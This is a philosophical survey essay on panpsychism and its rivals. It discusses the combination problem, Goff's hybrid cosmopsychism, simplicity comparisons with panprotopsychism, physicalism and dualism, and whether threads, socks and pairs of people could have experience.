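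Fusion is also hard to combine with the view that an electron's charge is, in itself, an experience. If the electron's experience disappears into the person's, its charge should disappear too, but electrons in working brains are still charged. Seager says there is little evidence of physical fusion in the brain, which is probably too warm and noisy for the quantum states that would most resemble it. He suggests that mental fusion might instead accompany a more ordinary physical process, such as many nerve cells firing in step. This could work if experience merely accompanies physical properties. But if the two are identical, each charge would have to survive as an aspect of the person's experience, which does not seem to be that detailed.

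### Goff's dilemma

The last proposal is to accept strong emergence, a possibility James allowed for when he mentioned a curious physical law. This avoids the combination problem, because the itch doesn't consist of anything smaller. But Seager points out that it removes the main reason for being a panpsychist. If a law can produce human experience from the experiences of particles, a law can also produce it from particles that feel nothing, which is what dualists believe.

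In *How Exactly does Panpsychism Help Explain Consciousness?*, Goff presents the difficulty as a dilemma. Constitutive panpsychists seem to inherit the physicalist's explanatory gap, and emergent panpsychists the dualist's problem of finding a causal role for experiences such as an itch.

Goff thinks that the explanatory gap and the knowledge argument are milder problems for panpsychists than for physicalists. He traces the gap for physicalists to the difference between quantitative concepts of brain processes and qualitative concepts of experiences, whereas panpsychists use qualitative concepts for the experiences of both the parts and the whole. He also thinks it much less obvious that the knowledge argument about Mary, a colour scientist who has never seen colours, has a counterpart against panpsychism. Cermeño Aínsa disagrees because he thinks someone could know what it was like to be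 every particle in a person and still not know what it was like to be the person.

Goff is right that panpsychism leaves a narrower explanatory gap than physicalism. Physicalists have to explain why there is any experience at all, while panpsychists start with experience and only have to explain how it combines. That is progress for someone who rejects physicalism because numbers and feelings seem too different. It doesn't help someone who relies on the zombie argument, where the size of the gap makes no difference. If conceivability implies possibility, one conceivable zombie made of conscious particles is enough to refute constitutive panpsychism.

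For the causal problem, Goff relies on a point made by the philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch. The claim that the physical world is causally closed could mean that every physical event has a sufficient physical cause, or that it has a sufficient cause among the smallest particles. One argument for closure is that neuroscientists have never found a gap in the brain's chain of physical causes. An emergentist panpsychist can accept this and say that the itch is itself a physical state of the brain, and so one of those causes, although it doesn't consist in states of the brain's parts.

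This reply is weaker than the one about the gap. If the itch affects the arm in a way that the particles alone would not, then some particles in the brain move differently from what physicists would predict, whether or not we call the itch physical. Carroll thinks the Core Theory rules out such exceptions, so the emergentist, much like the dualist, needs future physics to prove him wrong. Goff adds that emergentist panpsychism is still more unified than dualism because all its basic properties are experiences, but even if that is true, it doesn't give the itch a causal role.

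### Goff's hybrid cosmopsychism

Goff's own answer combines the two sides of the dilemma by starting from the universe instead of from particles. On his view, the basic things in physics are fields that extend throughout the universe, and particles are local disturbances in them. The fields are in themselves one immensely complicated experience that the universe has, though Goff doesn't suppose that the universe thinks or plans. When a brain reaches a certain state, a basic law creates a new subject but no new experience. The subject takes over part of the experience that the universe already had in that place, and gives it back when it ceases to exist. Goff compares this to a witch passing her headache to a passerby, who then feels the very same headache.

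The laws must determine exactly where there are new subjects (what Goff calls the Localization Principle) and which aspects of the universe's experience each subject takes over (the Thinning Principle). Thinning is necessary because the universe's experience in the wearer's head matches the physics there down to the smallest detail, and the wearer's experience doesn't. Goff asks us to imagine someone who sees a lake with trees around it and birds overhead, then passes on the experience of the trees and birds to another person and keeps the experience of the lake. Similarly, the wearer would take over the aspects that match the large-scale pattern of information in the brain, and the universe would keep the rest.

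Goff uses integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed. The theory defines a quantity called Φ, which measures how much the parts of a system affect one another as a whole, beyond what they do separately. Under this theory, a system is conscious if it has more Φ than any of its parts and more than any larger system it belongs to. Goff proposes that a part of the universe becomes a subject when it meets this condition, and that it takes over those aspects of the experience within it that support high Φ. He has to make an exception for the universe, since the original theory doesn't allow a person and the universe to be conscious at once.

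Starting from the universe rather than from particles makes the structure of experience easier to explain. A new subject that took over the experiences of separate particles would have only a collection of tiny feelings, with nothing corresponding to how the particles are related. If the universe has a single experience that already contains those relations, the laws need only pick out a simpler pattern from a more detailed one.

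Goff claims that this theory avoids both problems. The itch has physical effects because it is part of the field that moves the particles. That field behaves the same way whether the universe or the wearer has the experience, so physicists should find nothing unusual in brains. There is also no gap, because we can deduce that the wearer itches from the universe's experience and the laws.

If an explanation may include the laws that link one level with another, then dualism has no explanatory gap either. A dualist can deduce the itch from the state of the brain and a law that such states produce itches. Goff's advantage over the dualist is that his account gives the itch a causal role.

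Even this gain is incomplete, because by Goff's account the wearer's arm would move in the same way, and the wearer's body would still say "this itches", if the universe were the only subject that felt the itch. Dualism was unattractive partly because of the coincidence that people report itches just when they have them. Hybrid cosmopsychism explains why the report goes with an itch, but not why it goes with an itch that someone other than the universe has. That depends on the localization law happening to put a subject in the right place. In reply to a related objection, Goff says that an experience can't exist without a subject, so the subject is not a mere spectator. This is a good reason to think that some subject is needed, but the laws of physics work equally well whichever subject it is.

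### How the versions compare

Cermeño Aínsa compares the versions of panpsychism by two tests, whether each fits integrated information theory and whether it offers at least a hint of a solution to the combination problem. He reaches these results:

| Version | Fits integrated information theory? | Combination problem |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutive panpsychism, starting from particles | Yes | Unsolved, since no account of bonding convinces |
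| Cosmopsychism | No, since a person and the universe can't both be conscious | Returns in reverse, as the problem of getting many subjects from one |
| Strong emergence | No, since it needs an extra law | Avoided, but the view comes close to dualism |
| Fusion | Yes | Avoided, but nobody knows how fusion works |
| Panprotopsychism | Yes, with some caution | No subjects to combine, but they have to come from something |

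He concludes that fusion, which he calls weak emergence, and panprotopsychism are the most promising, perhaps in some combination.

Cermeño Aínsa's test of whether a view fits Tononi's integrated information theory is questionable in two ways. The theory is disputed, and he mentions that several prominent researchers have called it pseudoscience, so failing to fit it may not count against a view. He also seems to apply it unevenly. He rules out cosmopsychism because a conscious system can't belong to another conscious system. By the same rule, if the wearer's brain is conscious, the particles in it are not. Constitutive panpsychism should therefore fail too, because it holds that the wearer's itch consists in the experiences of those particles. By contrast, he rules out strong emergence partly because consciousness comes in degrees on the theory, but a basic law could produce more experience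 where there is more Φ.

With these corrections, fusion fits the theory best, since the particles' experiences are gone by the time the larger one exists. So on the versions that Cermeño Aínsa prefers, the particles in a conscious brain are not subjects. Panprotopsychists never make particles subjects, and on the fusion view these particles have stopped being subjects. If fusion is right, a philosopher who took his advice could still believe that the electrons in a sock have experience, but could not say that the wearer's itch consists of what the electrons in the wearer's brain feel.

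## Panpsychism and its rivals compared for simplicity

Goff defends panpsychism on the grounds of its simplicity, but he also thinks that electrons' experiences can't produce an itch without something further, such as a hidden aspect of those experiences or a hidden relation between them. Henry Taylor argues that once we count these additions, panprotopsychism is simpler. He doesn't conclude that panpsychism is hopeless, and he leaves aside arguments for it that don't depend on simplicity, such as Strawson's.

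### Taylor's count

Taylor starts from Goff's argument that any number of subjects could exist without making up a further subject. This is a more serious problem than not knowing how small experiences combine, because, if the argument works, they can't combine. It is a problem only for panpsychists, since panprotopsychists don't believe that particles are subjects.

Goff's first response is consciousness+, which adds an unknown aspect to each electron's experience. Panprotopsychists instead give the electron an unknown property meant to do the same job. These unknowns match one for one, so the two theories are equally mysterious up to this point. But Goff also believes that the electron has an experience, and nobody can say much about what it is like. Though Taylor allows that this experience may be only a little more mysterious to us than a bee's, panprotopsychists don't need it.

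He then applies his three kinds of simplicity. Panprotopsychists accept only the types of experience that people and animals have, while panpsychists also accept whatever types particles have. Panpsychists accept far more instances of experience too. For the electrons in a thirty-gram sock alone, panprotopsychists posit about 10^25 unknown properties, while Goff posits about 10^25 unknown aspects and as many experiences. Finally, Goff divides each basic property into aspects to escape an objection, and this division looks ad hoc. Panprotopsychists can leave each property undivided, so they don't need the notion of an aspect.

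Taylor considers several objections to this count. A panpsychist might say that the unknown aspects are the laws by which small experiences combine, and that scientists may one day discover them, as they may discover the laws of quantum gravity. He replies that these aspects belong to matter's intrinsic nature, which experiments can't reveal, and that panprotopsychists could also say that scientists may one day discover the unknown properties they posit.

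Another objection is that the panprotopsychist's property may also need two aspects, because it both underlies what an electron does and helps to produce experience. Taylor answers that one property can play both roles, just as a sock's thickness both keeps the foot warm and makes the shoe tight. Goff can't say the same about an electron's experience, because the argument about subjects was supposed to show that experience alone couldn't play the second role.

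Goff's other reply is that we don't fully understand the spatial relations between particles, and that the hidden nature of these relations explains how small subjects make up a large one. Taylor again counts panpsychism as less simple than panprotopsychism, because the hidden nature of the relations offsets the panprotopsychist's unknown properties, and the particles' experiences are extra. He thinks the same would be true of phenomenal bonding.

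Goff, however, has a separate reason to believe in this hidden nature. He argues that we understand spatial relations through mathematical models, and that nothing in the concrete world can be purely mathematical. If he is right, everyone has to accept the hidden nature, so it doesn't make panpsychism less simple than its rivals. Taylor replies that the usual arguments for hidden natures are directed against the view that a property is nothing but what it does, so they don't apply to being thirty centimetres apart, which isn't a power to do anything. This is true, but Goff's argument is about mathematics, not powers, so Taylor hasn't fully answered it. He can still say that panpsychists have to account for the particles' experiences, whoever is right about space.

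### Goff's two defences

Goff expected the complaint that consciousness+ is mysterious. He argued that supposing everything has consciousness+ is simpler than supposing that brains have consciousness and other things have unknown properties. Taylor asks what kind of simplicity this is. Attributing a feature to more things adds instances of that feature to a theory without reducing its kinds of thing or its ad hoc additions.

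This is a little unfair to Goff, who wasn't praising panpsychism for spreading experience widely. His point was that panpsychists need one kind of intrinsic nature and panprotopsychists need two. But whether that is true depends on what we count. According to panprotopsychists, the experience in a brain consists in the unknown properties of its particles, much as a sock consists in its threads. Someone who counts only basic kinds, as Schaffer recommends, will say that panprotopsychists have only one. The numbers of kinds of intrinsic nature are then:

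| Theory | Counting all kinds | Counting only basic kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Panpsychism with no hidden aspect | 1 | 1 |
| Panpsychism with consciousness+ | 2 | 2 |
| Panprotopsychism | 2 | 1 |

Panpsychism is simpler than its rivals only if it can do without the hidden aspect and if non-basic kinds also count in the comparison. Goff's version doesn't meet the first condition, because consciousness+ includes the hidden aspect.

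His other defence was that panpsychism gives us "partial understanding of every material property", while panprotopsychism gives us none. Taylor rejects this reasoning as circular, using his example of the ball in the opaque box.

Taylor adds that the promise would be worth little anyway, because Goff's view leaves just as much of the world unidentified. In the box analogy, Goff believes that the box contains a ball and something nobody can identify, while panprotopsychists believe that it contains only the unidentified thing.

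One version of Goff's defence isn't circular. If something has eaten holes in a sock, it is more sensible to blame moths than an unknown species of insect, because we already know that moths exist. Similarly, we know that experience exists, but we don't know that the panprotopsychist's properties do. This gives panpsychists only a small advantage, because we know that moths live in drawers, whereas the only experience we know of is that of people and animals, which is presumably very unlike an electron's.

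### What a panpsychist can say to Taylor

Taylor discusses only the solutions Goff offered in 2017, but panpsychists can choose others. He mentions in a footnote that Roelofs has solved the palette problem, another version of the combination problem, without adding anything to what exists. Solving the palette problem doesn't show how subjects combine. If Roelofs's idea of shared experiences were enough to explain how a larger subject comes about, panpsychists would need no hidden aspects. The electrons in the sock would have 10^25 experiences where panprotopsychists have 10^25 unknown properties, and Taylor could count only the new types of experience as extra. But sharing doesn't explain why there is a larger subject, so a panpsychist who relies on it has a simpler theory than Goff's but leaves more unexplained.

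Hybrid cosmopsychism, which Goff developed later, has basic laws in place of the hidden aspects. Taylor's complaint about numbers has little force against it, because it adds only one subject, the universe, to the people and animals that everyone accepts. But its laws count against its simplicity, and panprotopsychists who hold that experience follows from the properties of particles don't need any laws of this kind.

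A more radical reply is that panpsychists don't need to repair their theory, because the argument about subjects fails. Taylor assumes, as Goff does, that whatever we can coherently conceive is possible. Lee (2025), in *Rethinking the Motivation for Russellian Panpsychism*, argues that people can use this assumption against every theory of consciousness, including dualism and panprotopsychism, and that it leads to contradictory results. He recommends that everyone stop using such arguments. If panpsychists agreed, they could accept that we can conceive of conscious particles without a conscious person and draw no conclusion from it.

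But they would lose the zombie argument against physicalism. Lee accepts this and offers a different argument. He thinks that consciousness is precise, so that a creature either has it or doesn't. He argues that physicalists must then say where in evolution it first appeared, and that the only non-arbitrary answer is the origin of life. Many physicalists would deny that consciousness is precise and say that it emerged gradually, as multicellular life did. Lee's recommendation may therefore help panpsychists answer Taylor but weaken their case against physicalism.

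Panpsychists can also argue that panprotopsychism is too simple to explain experience. It has to derive experience from things that have none, and some philosophers think this is impossible. Rookmaaker (2024), in *An Argument for Micropsychism*, offers a new argument that it is impossible. Suppose a person's experience takes up space and so has parts. Everything true of the whole must then follow from what is true of the parts and how they are related. Relations give us only structural truths, about what causes what and how things are arranged. What an itch is like isn't structural, so it must follow from truths about the parts that aren't structural either. Rookmaaker concludes that these must be truths about what the parts experience.

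If this argument works, it rules out panprotopsychism, so simplicity can't help panprotopsychists. But they agree with nearly all of it. They also believe that particles have properties that aren't structural, and they say that these properties account for the itch without being experiences. Rookmaaker has to insist that only truths about experience could do this, which is what the two sides disagree about. As he points out, his conclusion is also narrower than panpsychism, because it covers only the parts of conscious things, such as brains, and leaves open whether the electrons in other things, such as socks, feel anything.

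Taylor attributes the panprotopsychists' gap to our ignorance of the properties involved, and panpsychists can say much the same about the gap between small and large experiences. Taylor finds no good reason to think either gap is more mysterious than the other, and says that intuitions will differ. Someone who shares Strawson's conviction that experience can't come from anything non-experiential will reasonably accept panpsychism despite its extra complexity, but their reason would be that conviction rather than simplicity.

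### Building the world from experience alone

Panpsychists also compare their theory with physicalism, and here they need to show that it posits only one basic kind of thing. Idealist panpsychists hold that basic reality consists only of experiences. All the facts of physics and all human experiences follow from these, and an ideal reasoner could work out how. In *Idealist Panpsychism and Spacetime Structure* (2023), Damian Aleksiev considers this the simplest form of panpsychism and says that it posits as few kinds of thing as physicalism does, but he argues that it is false.

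Most critics ask how an electron's experience could help make up a person's. Aleksiev asks how experiences could make up the physical world, which he describes as the hard problem of consciousness in reverse. His example is spacetime. In the theory of relativity, the separation between two events is a quantity called the interval, s, which in its simplest form is:

s² = c²t² − x² − y² − z²

Here t is the time between the events; x, y and z are the distances between them in three directions; and c is the speed of light. Suppose a fibre snaps at the toe of a long sock and another snaps at the cuff, thirty centimetres away. Light covers that distance in about a nanosecond. s² is negative if the fibres snap at the same moment, about zero if the second snaps one nanosecond after the first, and positive if it snaps two nanoseconds after. When s² is negative, no signal could have travelled from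 one event to the other.

Aleksiev looks for something in human experience with this structure and doesn't find it. The distances we see between things are never negative, and neither is the time between an earlier experience and a later one. We can also speak of distances between qualities, as when we say that red is closer to pink than to green. But if two qualities are at zero distance, they are the same quality, while two snapping fibres at zero interval are still two events. He then argues as follows:

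1. No human experience has the structure of spacetime.
2. If the basic experiences underlying spacetime had this structure everywhere, human experiences would have it too.
3. So the basic experiences don't have it everywhere.
4. So nobody could deduce the structure of spacetime from them, and idealist panpsychism is false.

The second step relies on Aleksiev's principle that if something has a property throughout, whatever consists in it has that property too, just as any piece of a uniformly red object is red. This is doubtful as a general rule. Every bit of the wool in a sock has weight, but the knitting pattern, which consists in how the wool is arranged, weighs nothing. If human experience corresponds to a pattern in the brain's activity, as Goff believes, it may similarly lack a structure that everything underlying it has.

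Goff makes the related claim that a person's experience is a thinned-out version of the universe's. Aleksiev replies that this thinning needs laws, and that a theory with such laws no longer has only experiences at its base. Even if Aleksiev's argument fails, idealist panpsychists still haven't explained how experiences could make up spacetime.

Panpsychists can avoid this problem most easily by accepting some facts about spacetime as basic alongside experience. Aleksiev calls this impure panpsychism and points out that it has two basic kinds of thing, as dualism does. Goff claims in *How Exactly does Panpsychism Help Explain Consciousness?* that panpsychism is more unified than dualism because all its basic properties are experiential, but this is true only of pure panpsychism. An impure panpsychist could still say that dualists need extra laws to connect brains with experiences and that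 constitutive panpsychists don't, but this would be an advantage in the number of laws, not the number of basic kinds.

### Kinds against undefined notions

In *Measuring the simplicity of panpsychism* (*Philosophical Inquiries*, 2025), Taufiqurrahman compares panpsychism with functionalism. He finds that monistic panpsychism, on which there is only one basic kind of thing, is simpler than functionalism in what it says exists. But this advantage disappears when undefined notions and principles are also counted, and versions of panpsychism with two basic kinds are no simpler than functionalism. He concludes that panpsychism is neither inherently simpler nor inherently more complex than its rivals.

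Counting undefined notions should favour functionalists. They define an itch by what causes it and what it makes a person do, so they need no separate notion of what it is like. Panpsychists think that a description of what something does always leaves experience out, so they have to take "experience" as undefined. They also rely on the notion of an intrinsic nature, and many of them need a notion of bonding or of a hidden aspect.

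The advantage in the kinds of things posited is easier to dispute. One might say that functionalists posit functional states in addition to the physical states that play the functional roles. A functionalist would probably answer that functional states are no more an addition than being a timekeeper is an addition to a clock. If so, functionalists who are also physicalists have one basic kind of thing, as monistic panpsychists do, and they define more with it.

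### The commitments side by side

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes physicalism as simple and unified but arguably unable to account for consciousness, and dualism as leaving nature disunified. Panpsychism is supposed to combine the unity of physicalism with a place for experience. How far it succeeds differs between its versions:

| Theory | Basic kinds of thing | Basic laws | Undefined notions | Unexplained facts |
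|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicalism | One, physical | Those of physics | Those of physics | Why brain processes feel like anything (disputed: Carroll expects a physical explanation) |
| Dualism | Two, physical and conscious | Those of physics, and laws linking brain states to experiences | Those of physics, and experience | How experiences can affect the body |
| Panprotopsychism | One, with an unknown nature (disputed: Goff counts two kinds of nature) | Those of physics | Those of physics, intrinsic nature, and one for the unknown properties | What the properties are and how they yield experience |
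| Constitutive panpsychism | One, experience (disputed: two if spacetime or a hidden aspect is also basic) | Those of physics | Those of physics, intrinsic nature, experience, and perhaps bonding | How many subjects make up one |
| Emergent panpsychism | One, experience (disputed: Cermeño Aínsa likens it to dualism) | Those of physics, and laws linking small experiences to large ones | Those of physics, intrinsic nature and experience | How the new experiences can affect the body |

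Physicalism has the fewest commitments in the first three columns, so the case against it has to come from the last column. Its entries vary a little between versions. Goff allows that physicalists may believe in an intrinsic nature behind mass and charge, provided they don't posit it to explain consciousness. A physicalist who believes this shares one of the panpsychist's undefined notions, and so has more undefined notions than a structuralist does.

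Physicalists can also reverse Goff's appeal to continuity. A reader commented under *The Simplicity Argument for Panpsychism* that a physicalist can say that since everything else is merely physical, the simplest view is that we are too. The reader thought consciousness was a better starting point, because we are surer of it than of anything else. But we can be sure that we have experiences without being sure that they are more than physical, so this certainty doesn't settle which way the argument should run.

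The number of laws dualists need is also open to dispute. Smart imagined many, one for each sort of experience. A dualist could instead adopt a single general law, for example that a system has experience whenever it meets Tononi's condition on integrated information, though the law would also have to settle what each experience is like. Emergent panpsychists need a law of the same kind, since on their view the experiences of particles don't guarantee any experience in the whole. The two theories therefore need about the same number of laws.

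The remaining advantage of emergent panpsychism is the unity that Goff claims for it. But to get that unity, emergent panpsychists posit, for each sock, 10^25 experiences that dualists do not, and removing those experiences would not shorten the laws.

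## Whether fibres, threads and socks have experience

The figure of 10^25 experiences per sock covers only the electrons. Panpsychists who accept it still have to decide whether the larger things in a sock, from keratin molecules to the sock itself, have experiences of their own.

Mørch (2018), in *Is the Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness Compatible with Russellian Panpsychism?*, distinguishes three ways a thing can count as conscious. A person is conscious as a whole, with a single point of view. A table may have conscious parts without being conscious as a whole. A neuron may count as conscious only because it is part of a larger thing that is conscious as a whole. On her definition, panpsychists hold that everything is conscious in at least one of these ways, but they can disagree about which applies to a thread.

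### Unities and aggregates

Many panpsychists divide things into unities, which can be conscious as wholes, and mere aggregates, which can't. The German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz (1646–1716) drew this line strictly. He believed that reality consists of monads, simple things without parts that have perceptions, only some of them conscious. In his *Monadology* he imagined a thinking machine large enough to walk into like a mill. Visitors would see parts pushing one another but nothing to explain a perception, so he concluded that we should look for perception "in the simple substance and not in the composite". In his view, molecules, fibres, threads, socks and brains are all aggregates, and a person's mind is a single monad rather than the brain's parts taken together.

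Alfred North Whitehead, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits with the most significant defence of panpsychism in the twentieth century, thought that the world consists of brief events, each with a trace of something mental. In a living body these events work together, so their mental side makes a difference to the whole. In lifeless matter, he wrote, they "thwart each other, and average out". On this view a sheep can be conscious as a whole but a sock can't, although the events in both have some mentality.

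This agrees with what most people would say about sheep and socks, but it needs a test for what counts as a unity. A reader commenting on *Composite Subjectivity and the Panpsychic Universe*, a blog post by Luke Roelofs, quoted a test from a 1952 book by the French philosopher Raymond Ruyer. If the parts of a thing affect each other only superficially and step by step, the thing is an aggregate, however intelligent its parts are. So the molecules in a cloud may have experience, as the people in a crowd do, but the cloud and the crowd don't. A thread is an aggregate by this test, since a tug on one fibre reaches the others only through friction between neighbours. But signals in a brain also pass from cell to cell, and Roelofs doubts that the test marks any basic difference between organisms and machines. A wool fibre is also hard to classify, because sulphur bonds join its keratin molecules,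 so it holds together much better than a heap but not as well as a single molecule.

### Universalism

Roelofs rejects the division into unities and aggregates in favour of universalism about experience. If people are conscious because they consist of conscious matter, then so are tables, all the air in a room, and a person together with all the air in the room. Anything whose particles have mass has some mass itself, however its particles are arranged, and Roelofs argues that experience should behave in the same way if it is equally basic. The philosopher David Lewis argued similarly that any things, however unrelated, make up a further thing, such as a "trout-turkey", which consists of the front half of a trout and the back half of a turkey and which is conscious on Roelofs's view.

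Roelofs's book *Combining Minds* states the underlying principle, Experience Inheritance: if any part of a thing has an experience, the whole thing has that same experience. A keratin molecule therefore has the experiences of its electrons, a fibre has those of its molecules, and the sock has them all. The wearer and the sock also make up a thing, which has the wearer's itch because the wearer does. Roelofs doesn't count the whole's experience as an addition to the world, because the part and the whole share a single experience. This matters for how parsimonious universalism is.

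Most panpsychists try to avoid this result. Mørch argues that it has problems beyond strangeness. We can't imagine an electron's experience, but that may only be because our imagination is limited. It is harder even to make sense of the experience of a toe together with a piece of a shoe, or of an arbitrary 30% of the part of a brain that supports consciousness, which might have to think 30% of a thought. If two people are fighting and each thinks the other is wrong, the pair would have both of these conflicting thoughts. She accepts that universalists can probably find a reply.

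Roelofs can give a good answer to the problem of the contradictory thoughts. Besides Experience Inheritance, Roelofs has a conditional principle for experiences that do something useful, such as guiding what a person says. A whole shares a part's experience of this kind, along with its use, only to the extent that the part is connected with the rest, so that the experience responds to and helps control what happens elsewhere in the whole. The two fighters aren't connected in this way, so there is no single thinker who believes a contradiction. But if the two thoughts merely occur in the pair, with no point of view from which both are present, it is hard to see how the pair differs from what Mørch calls a thing that is conscious only in its parts.

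### Integrated information

Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, which Goff used in his hybrid cosmopsychism, gives a more definite test for being a unity. Suppose there are two switches, each either on or off, and at every tick of a clock each switch takes the position the other had. Someone who knows both positions now can work out both positions at the next tick. This narrows four equally likely possibilities to one, which is two bits of information. If each switch is considered alone, both bits are lost, because its next position depends only on the other switch. All the information in this pair is therefore integrated. If each switch instead kept its own position, knowing both would again give two bits, but considering the switches separately would lose nothing, so the pair would have no integrated information.

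The theory's formulas are more complicated than this. They cover the past as well as the future, every way of dividing a system into parts, and every scale at which one could describe it, such as atoms or neurons. In the current version, one number determines which systems are conscious and another, Φ, measures how much consciousness each has, but the difference doesn't matter for socks.

Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) explain in *Integrated information theory* that, under the theory, a conscious patch of matter has to be more integrated than any patch that overlaps it. Conscious patches therefore never overlap each other, and every piece of matter belongs to exactly one of them at any time, though their edges shift as matter moves. Nearly all of these patches have almost no content, and Tononi and his colleagues call them "ontological dust".

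A thread would probably contain an enormous number of tiny subjects without being a subject itself, and the same goes for a sock. The atoms in a keratin molecule share electrons, so the state of one depends heavily on the state of its neighbours. Two fibres in a thread only press and rub against each other, and someone could draw one out without changing much inside the other. Separating the fibres would lose far less information than cutting through a molecule, so the most integrated parts, and hence the subjects, are probably single molecules or something smaller. Roelofs and Buchanan (2018), in *Panpsychism, intuitions, and the great chain of being*, likewise take the theory to imply that nearly all free-floating atoms and molecules are conscious.

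Electrons are a harder case because, as Mørch points out, the theory applies only to systems with separate elements, and the fields of physics are continuous. Under one proposal for extending the theory to fields, a lone electron would have a little consciousness, but under other extensions it might not. Quarks never occur alone, so they could be conscious only as parts of something larger, such as a proton.

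In an awake brain, many neurons affect each other, so a large area of the brain is more integrated than any of its parts. That area is conscious as a whole, but its molecules are not. Mørch suggests that in deep sleep the integration of this area may fall below that of some of its parts, which would then become separately conscious. If so, a person in dreamless sleep, like a sock, contains many small subjects but no large one.

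These are estimates, because nobody has calculated Φ for any real physical system. Barrett and colleagues explain that researchers have calculated it only for toy systems of on/off units like the two switches. The formulas require that a system's next state depend only on its present one. At many scales of description, a brain's next state also depends on earlier ones, so the formulas cannot be applied. The estimate for threads relies only on how weakly fibres interact.

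Russellian panpsychists have a further reason for caution, because they think that differences in behaviour come from differences in experience. Mørch imagines a silicon brain whose artificial neurons work just like ordinary ones. Under the theory, it could have exactly the same experience as an ordinary brain, since the detail inside a neuron makes no difference. Carbon and silicon atoms behave differently, but no difference in experience could explain this, because under the theory the atoms in a conscious brain have no experiences of their own. Mørch concludes that the two views are incompatible as they stand, though she thinks small changes to the theory might reconcile them.

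### Where a law could draw the line

A panpsychist can also hold that basic laws of nature make brains subjects, as Goff does in hybrid cosmopsychism. The electrons, threads and sock would then be places where the universe has experience, but not subjects themselves. In *How Exactly does Panpsychism Help Explain Consciousness?* Goff assumes that not every large object becomes a subject. But in an earlier chapter he had argued that there is no good place for such a law to draw the line.

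Suppose that a basic law gives a thread of a hundred fibres an experience of its own but gives none to two fibres twisted together. If someone pulls the fibres out one at a time, the experience must end when one particular fibre comes out, perhaps when the count drops from 37 to 36. It is hard to believe that a basic law of nature would depend on that exact number. The word "thread" doesn't raise the same problem. There may be no fact about whether 36 fibres are still a thread, but only because nobody has decided how many fibres the word requires, and we could set the minimum at twenty or forty without learning anything new about the fibres.

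The main dispute is whether experience can have a fuzzy border like this. Roelofs argues that a property can have one only if it consists in degrees of something else, as being a thread consists partly in having enough fibres. A fundamental property doesn't consist in anything else. Goff (2014), in *Orthodox property dualism+the linguistic theory of vagueness=panpsychism*, compares experience with being tall. "Tall" is vague because we haven't chosen between precise meanings, such as being at least six feet or at least six feet and one inch. But "has an inner life" doesn't seem to have different precise meanings to choose from, and an inner life much poorer than another is still an inner life.

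One can avoid the problem for the thread by denying that it ever had an experience of its own. Nobody can say that about a person, so Goff starts with one. He imagines God turning Lot's wife into a pillar of salt, as in the Bible, but by altering one particle at a time. If she is conscious and the salt is not, a slight change to a single particle must have ended her consciousness. Roelofs imagines a similar series between a brain and a table leg, and there is another between the wearer's brain and a thread. The steps in this last series are much smaller than the removal of a fibre, which takes away about 10^19 electrons at once.

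Goff compares a law with such an exact cut-off to an imaginary discovery that a blue balloon turns pink whenever it contains exactly 42% of one kind of elastic, 38% of another and 20% of a third, and has a particular thickness and diameter, exact to a tiny fraction of a millimetre. Everyone would look for something more general behind this rather than accept it as a basic law. Goff concludes that it is better to say the pillar of salt has experience too, and by the same reasoning so does a table or a sock.

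Goff allows that a law requiring at least four particles would not be arbitrary in the same way, because the numbers are so small. His argument therefore supports experience in the sock but leaves open whether an electron has any. This is an odd result for a panpsychist, because most panpsychists assert that electrons have experience and, as he later said, deny that socks do. He also aimed the argument at dualists who rely on arguments such as the one about zombies and who think that vagueness is only a feature of language. They could give up one of these commitments rather than accept his conclusion. Robinson, in *A Wake Up Call*, replies that we need not accept Goff's conclusion but agrees that he has set dualists an important challenge.

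One way to resist is to accept a sharp threshold and deny that it is arbitrary. The rule in integrated information theory gives a sharp result without mentioning any number of fibres or neurons, just as an election has a definite winner even when a single vote decides it. One particle could then make the difference between one subject and many. That is surprising, but the rule contains no strangely exact values, so it avoids the objection raised by the comparison with the balloon. A law that merely lists conditions that brains happen to meet is still open to that objection.

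Another reply is that experience does have borderline cases. Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025), in *When Counting Conscious Subjects*, argue that there may be no definite number of subjects in a given place. We can't imagine this, but we can't imagine a bat's experience of echolocation either, and that doesn't show that bats have none. Physicalists who think that being conscious is a matter of how a brain works can easily accept borderline cases, since a brain can work in the required way to a greater or lesser degree.

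Panpsychists regard experience as fundamental, so it is harder for them to accept that a thread could be a borderline case of something with experience. Constitutive panpsychists reply that only the experiences of the smallest things are fundamental. A person's experience consists in those smaller experiences, as a party consists in people dancing and drinking, and there can be borderline cases of a party. So it might be definite that the electrons in a thread have experience and indefinite whether the thread does. Michael Tye has proposed a similar combination. According to a review of his book *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he holds that all the simplest physical things have a basic ingredient of consciousness, with no borderline cases, and that full consciousness arises only when wholes represent things in a suitable way. The reviewer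 doubts that this escapes Tye's own objections to rival views. The difficulty for constitutive panpsychists is that either there is something it is like to be the thread or there isn't, and this doesn't seem to be up to us in the way that the number of guests needed for a party is.

### A pair of people

In *The Simplicity Intuition and Its Hidden Influence on Philosophy of Mind*, David Barnett (2008) starts with a pair of people, which seems a much clearer case than a thread. He asks what it was like to be Descartes as he wrote his *Meditations*, what it was like to be Thomas Hobbes as he fled the English Civil War, and then what it was like to be the pair of them. The last question seems absurd. If two people pinch their own arms at the same moment, each feels a pain, but the pair feels nothing.

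Barnett considers several explanations for why a pair of people seems incapable of experience. Perhaps a pair has too few parts, but the whole population of the world seems no more capable of experience, and it is absurd to suppose that everyone is in agony while the population is in bliss. Perhaps the problem is that the parts are people, but a pair of carrots or neurons is no better. Perhaps the two people don't interact in the right way, so Barnett imagines shrinking Descartes and Hobbes and training them to do the work of the two halves of the mathematician Pierre de Fermat's brain. Fermat might stay conscious throughout, but the pair inside his skull still seems incapable of feeling anything. Finally, perhaps a pair is only a collection and not a structure, but if the two men arranged themselves in the shape of a throne, the throne would seem no more able to feel.

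Barnett then combines all these factors by imagining a human body seen through magic goggles that show its particles, spread out like the stars of a galaxy. He thinks that even a body, seen this way, seems incapable of having experience. He concludes that our ordinary idea of a conscious being is the idea of something simple, without parts. He doesn't say in the 2008 paper whether this idea is correct. In *You are Simple* he argues that it is, though he doesn't expect to convince confident materialists. Rickabaugh defends the argument against its critics in *Why There is No Us in Consciousness* (2025).

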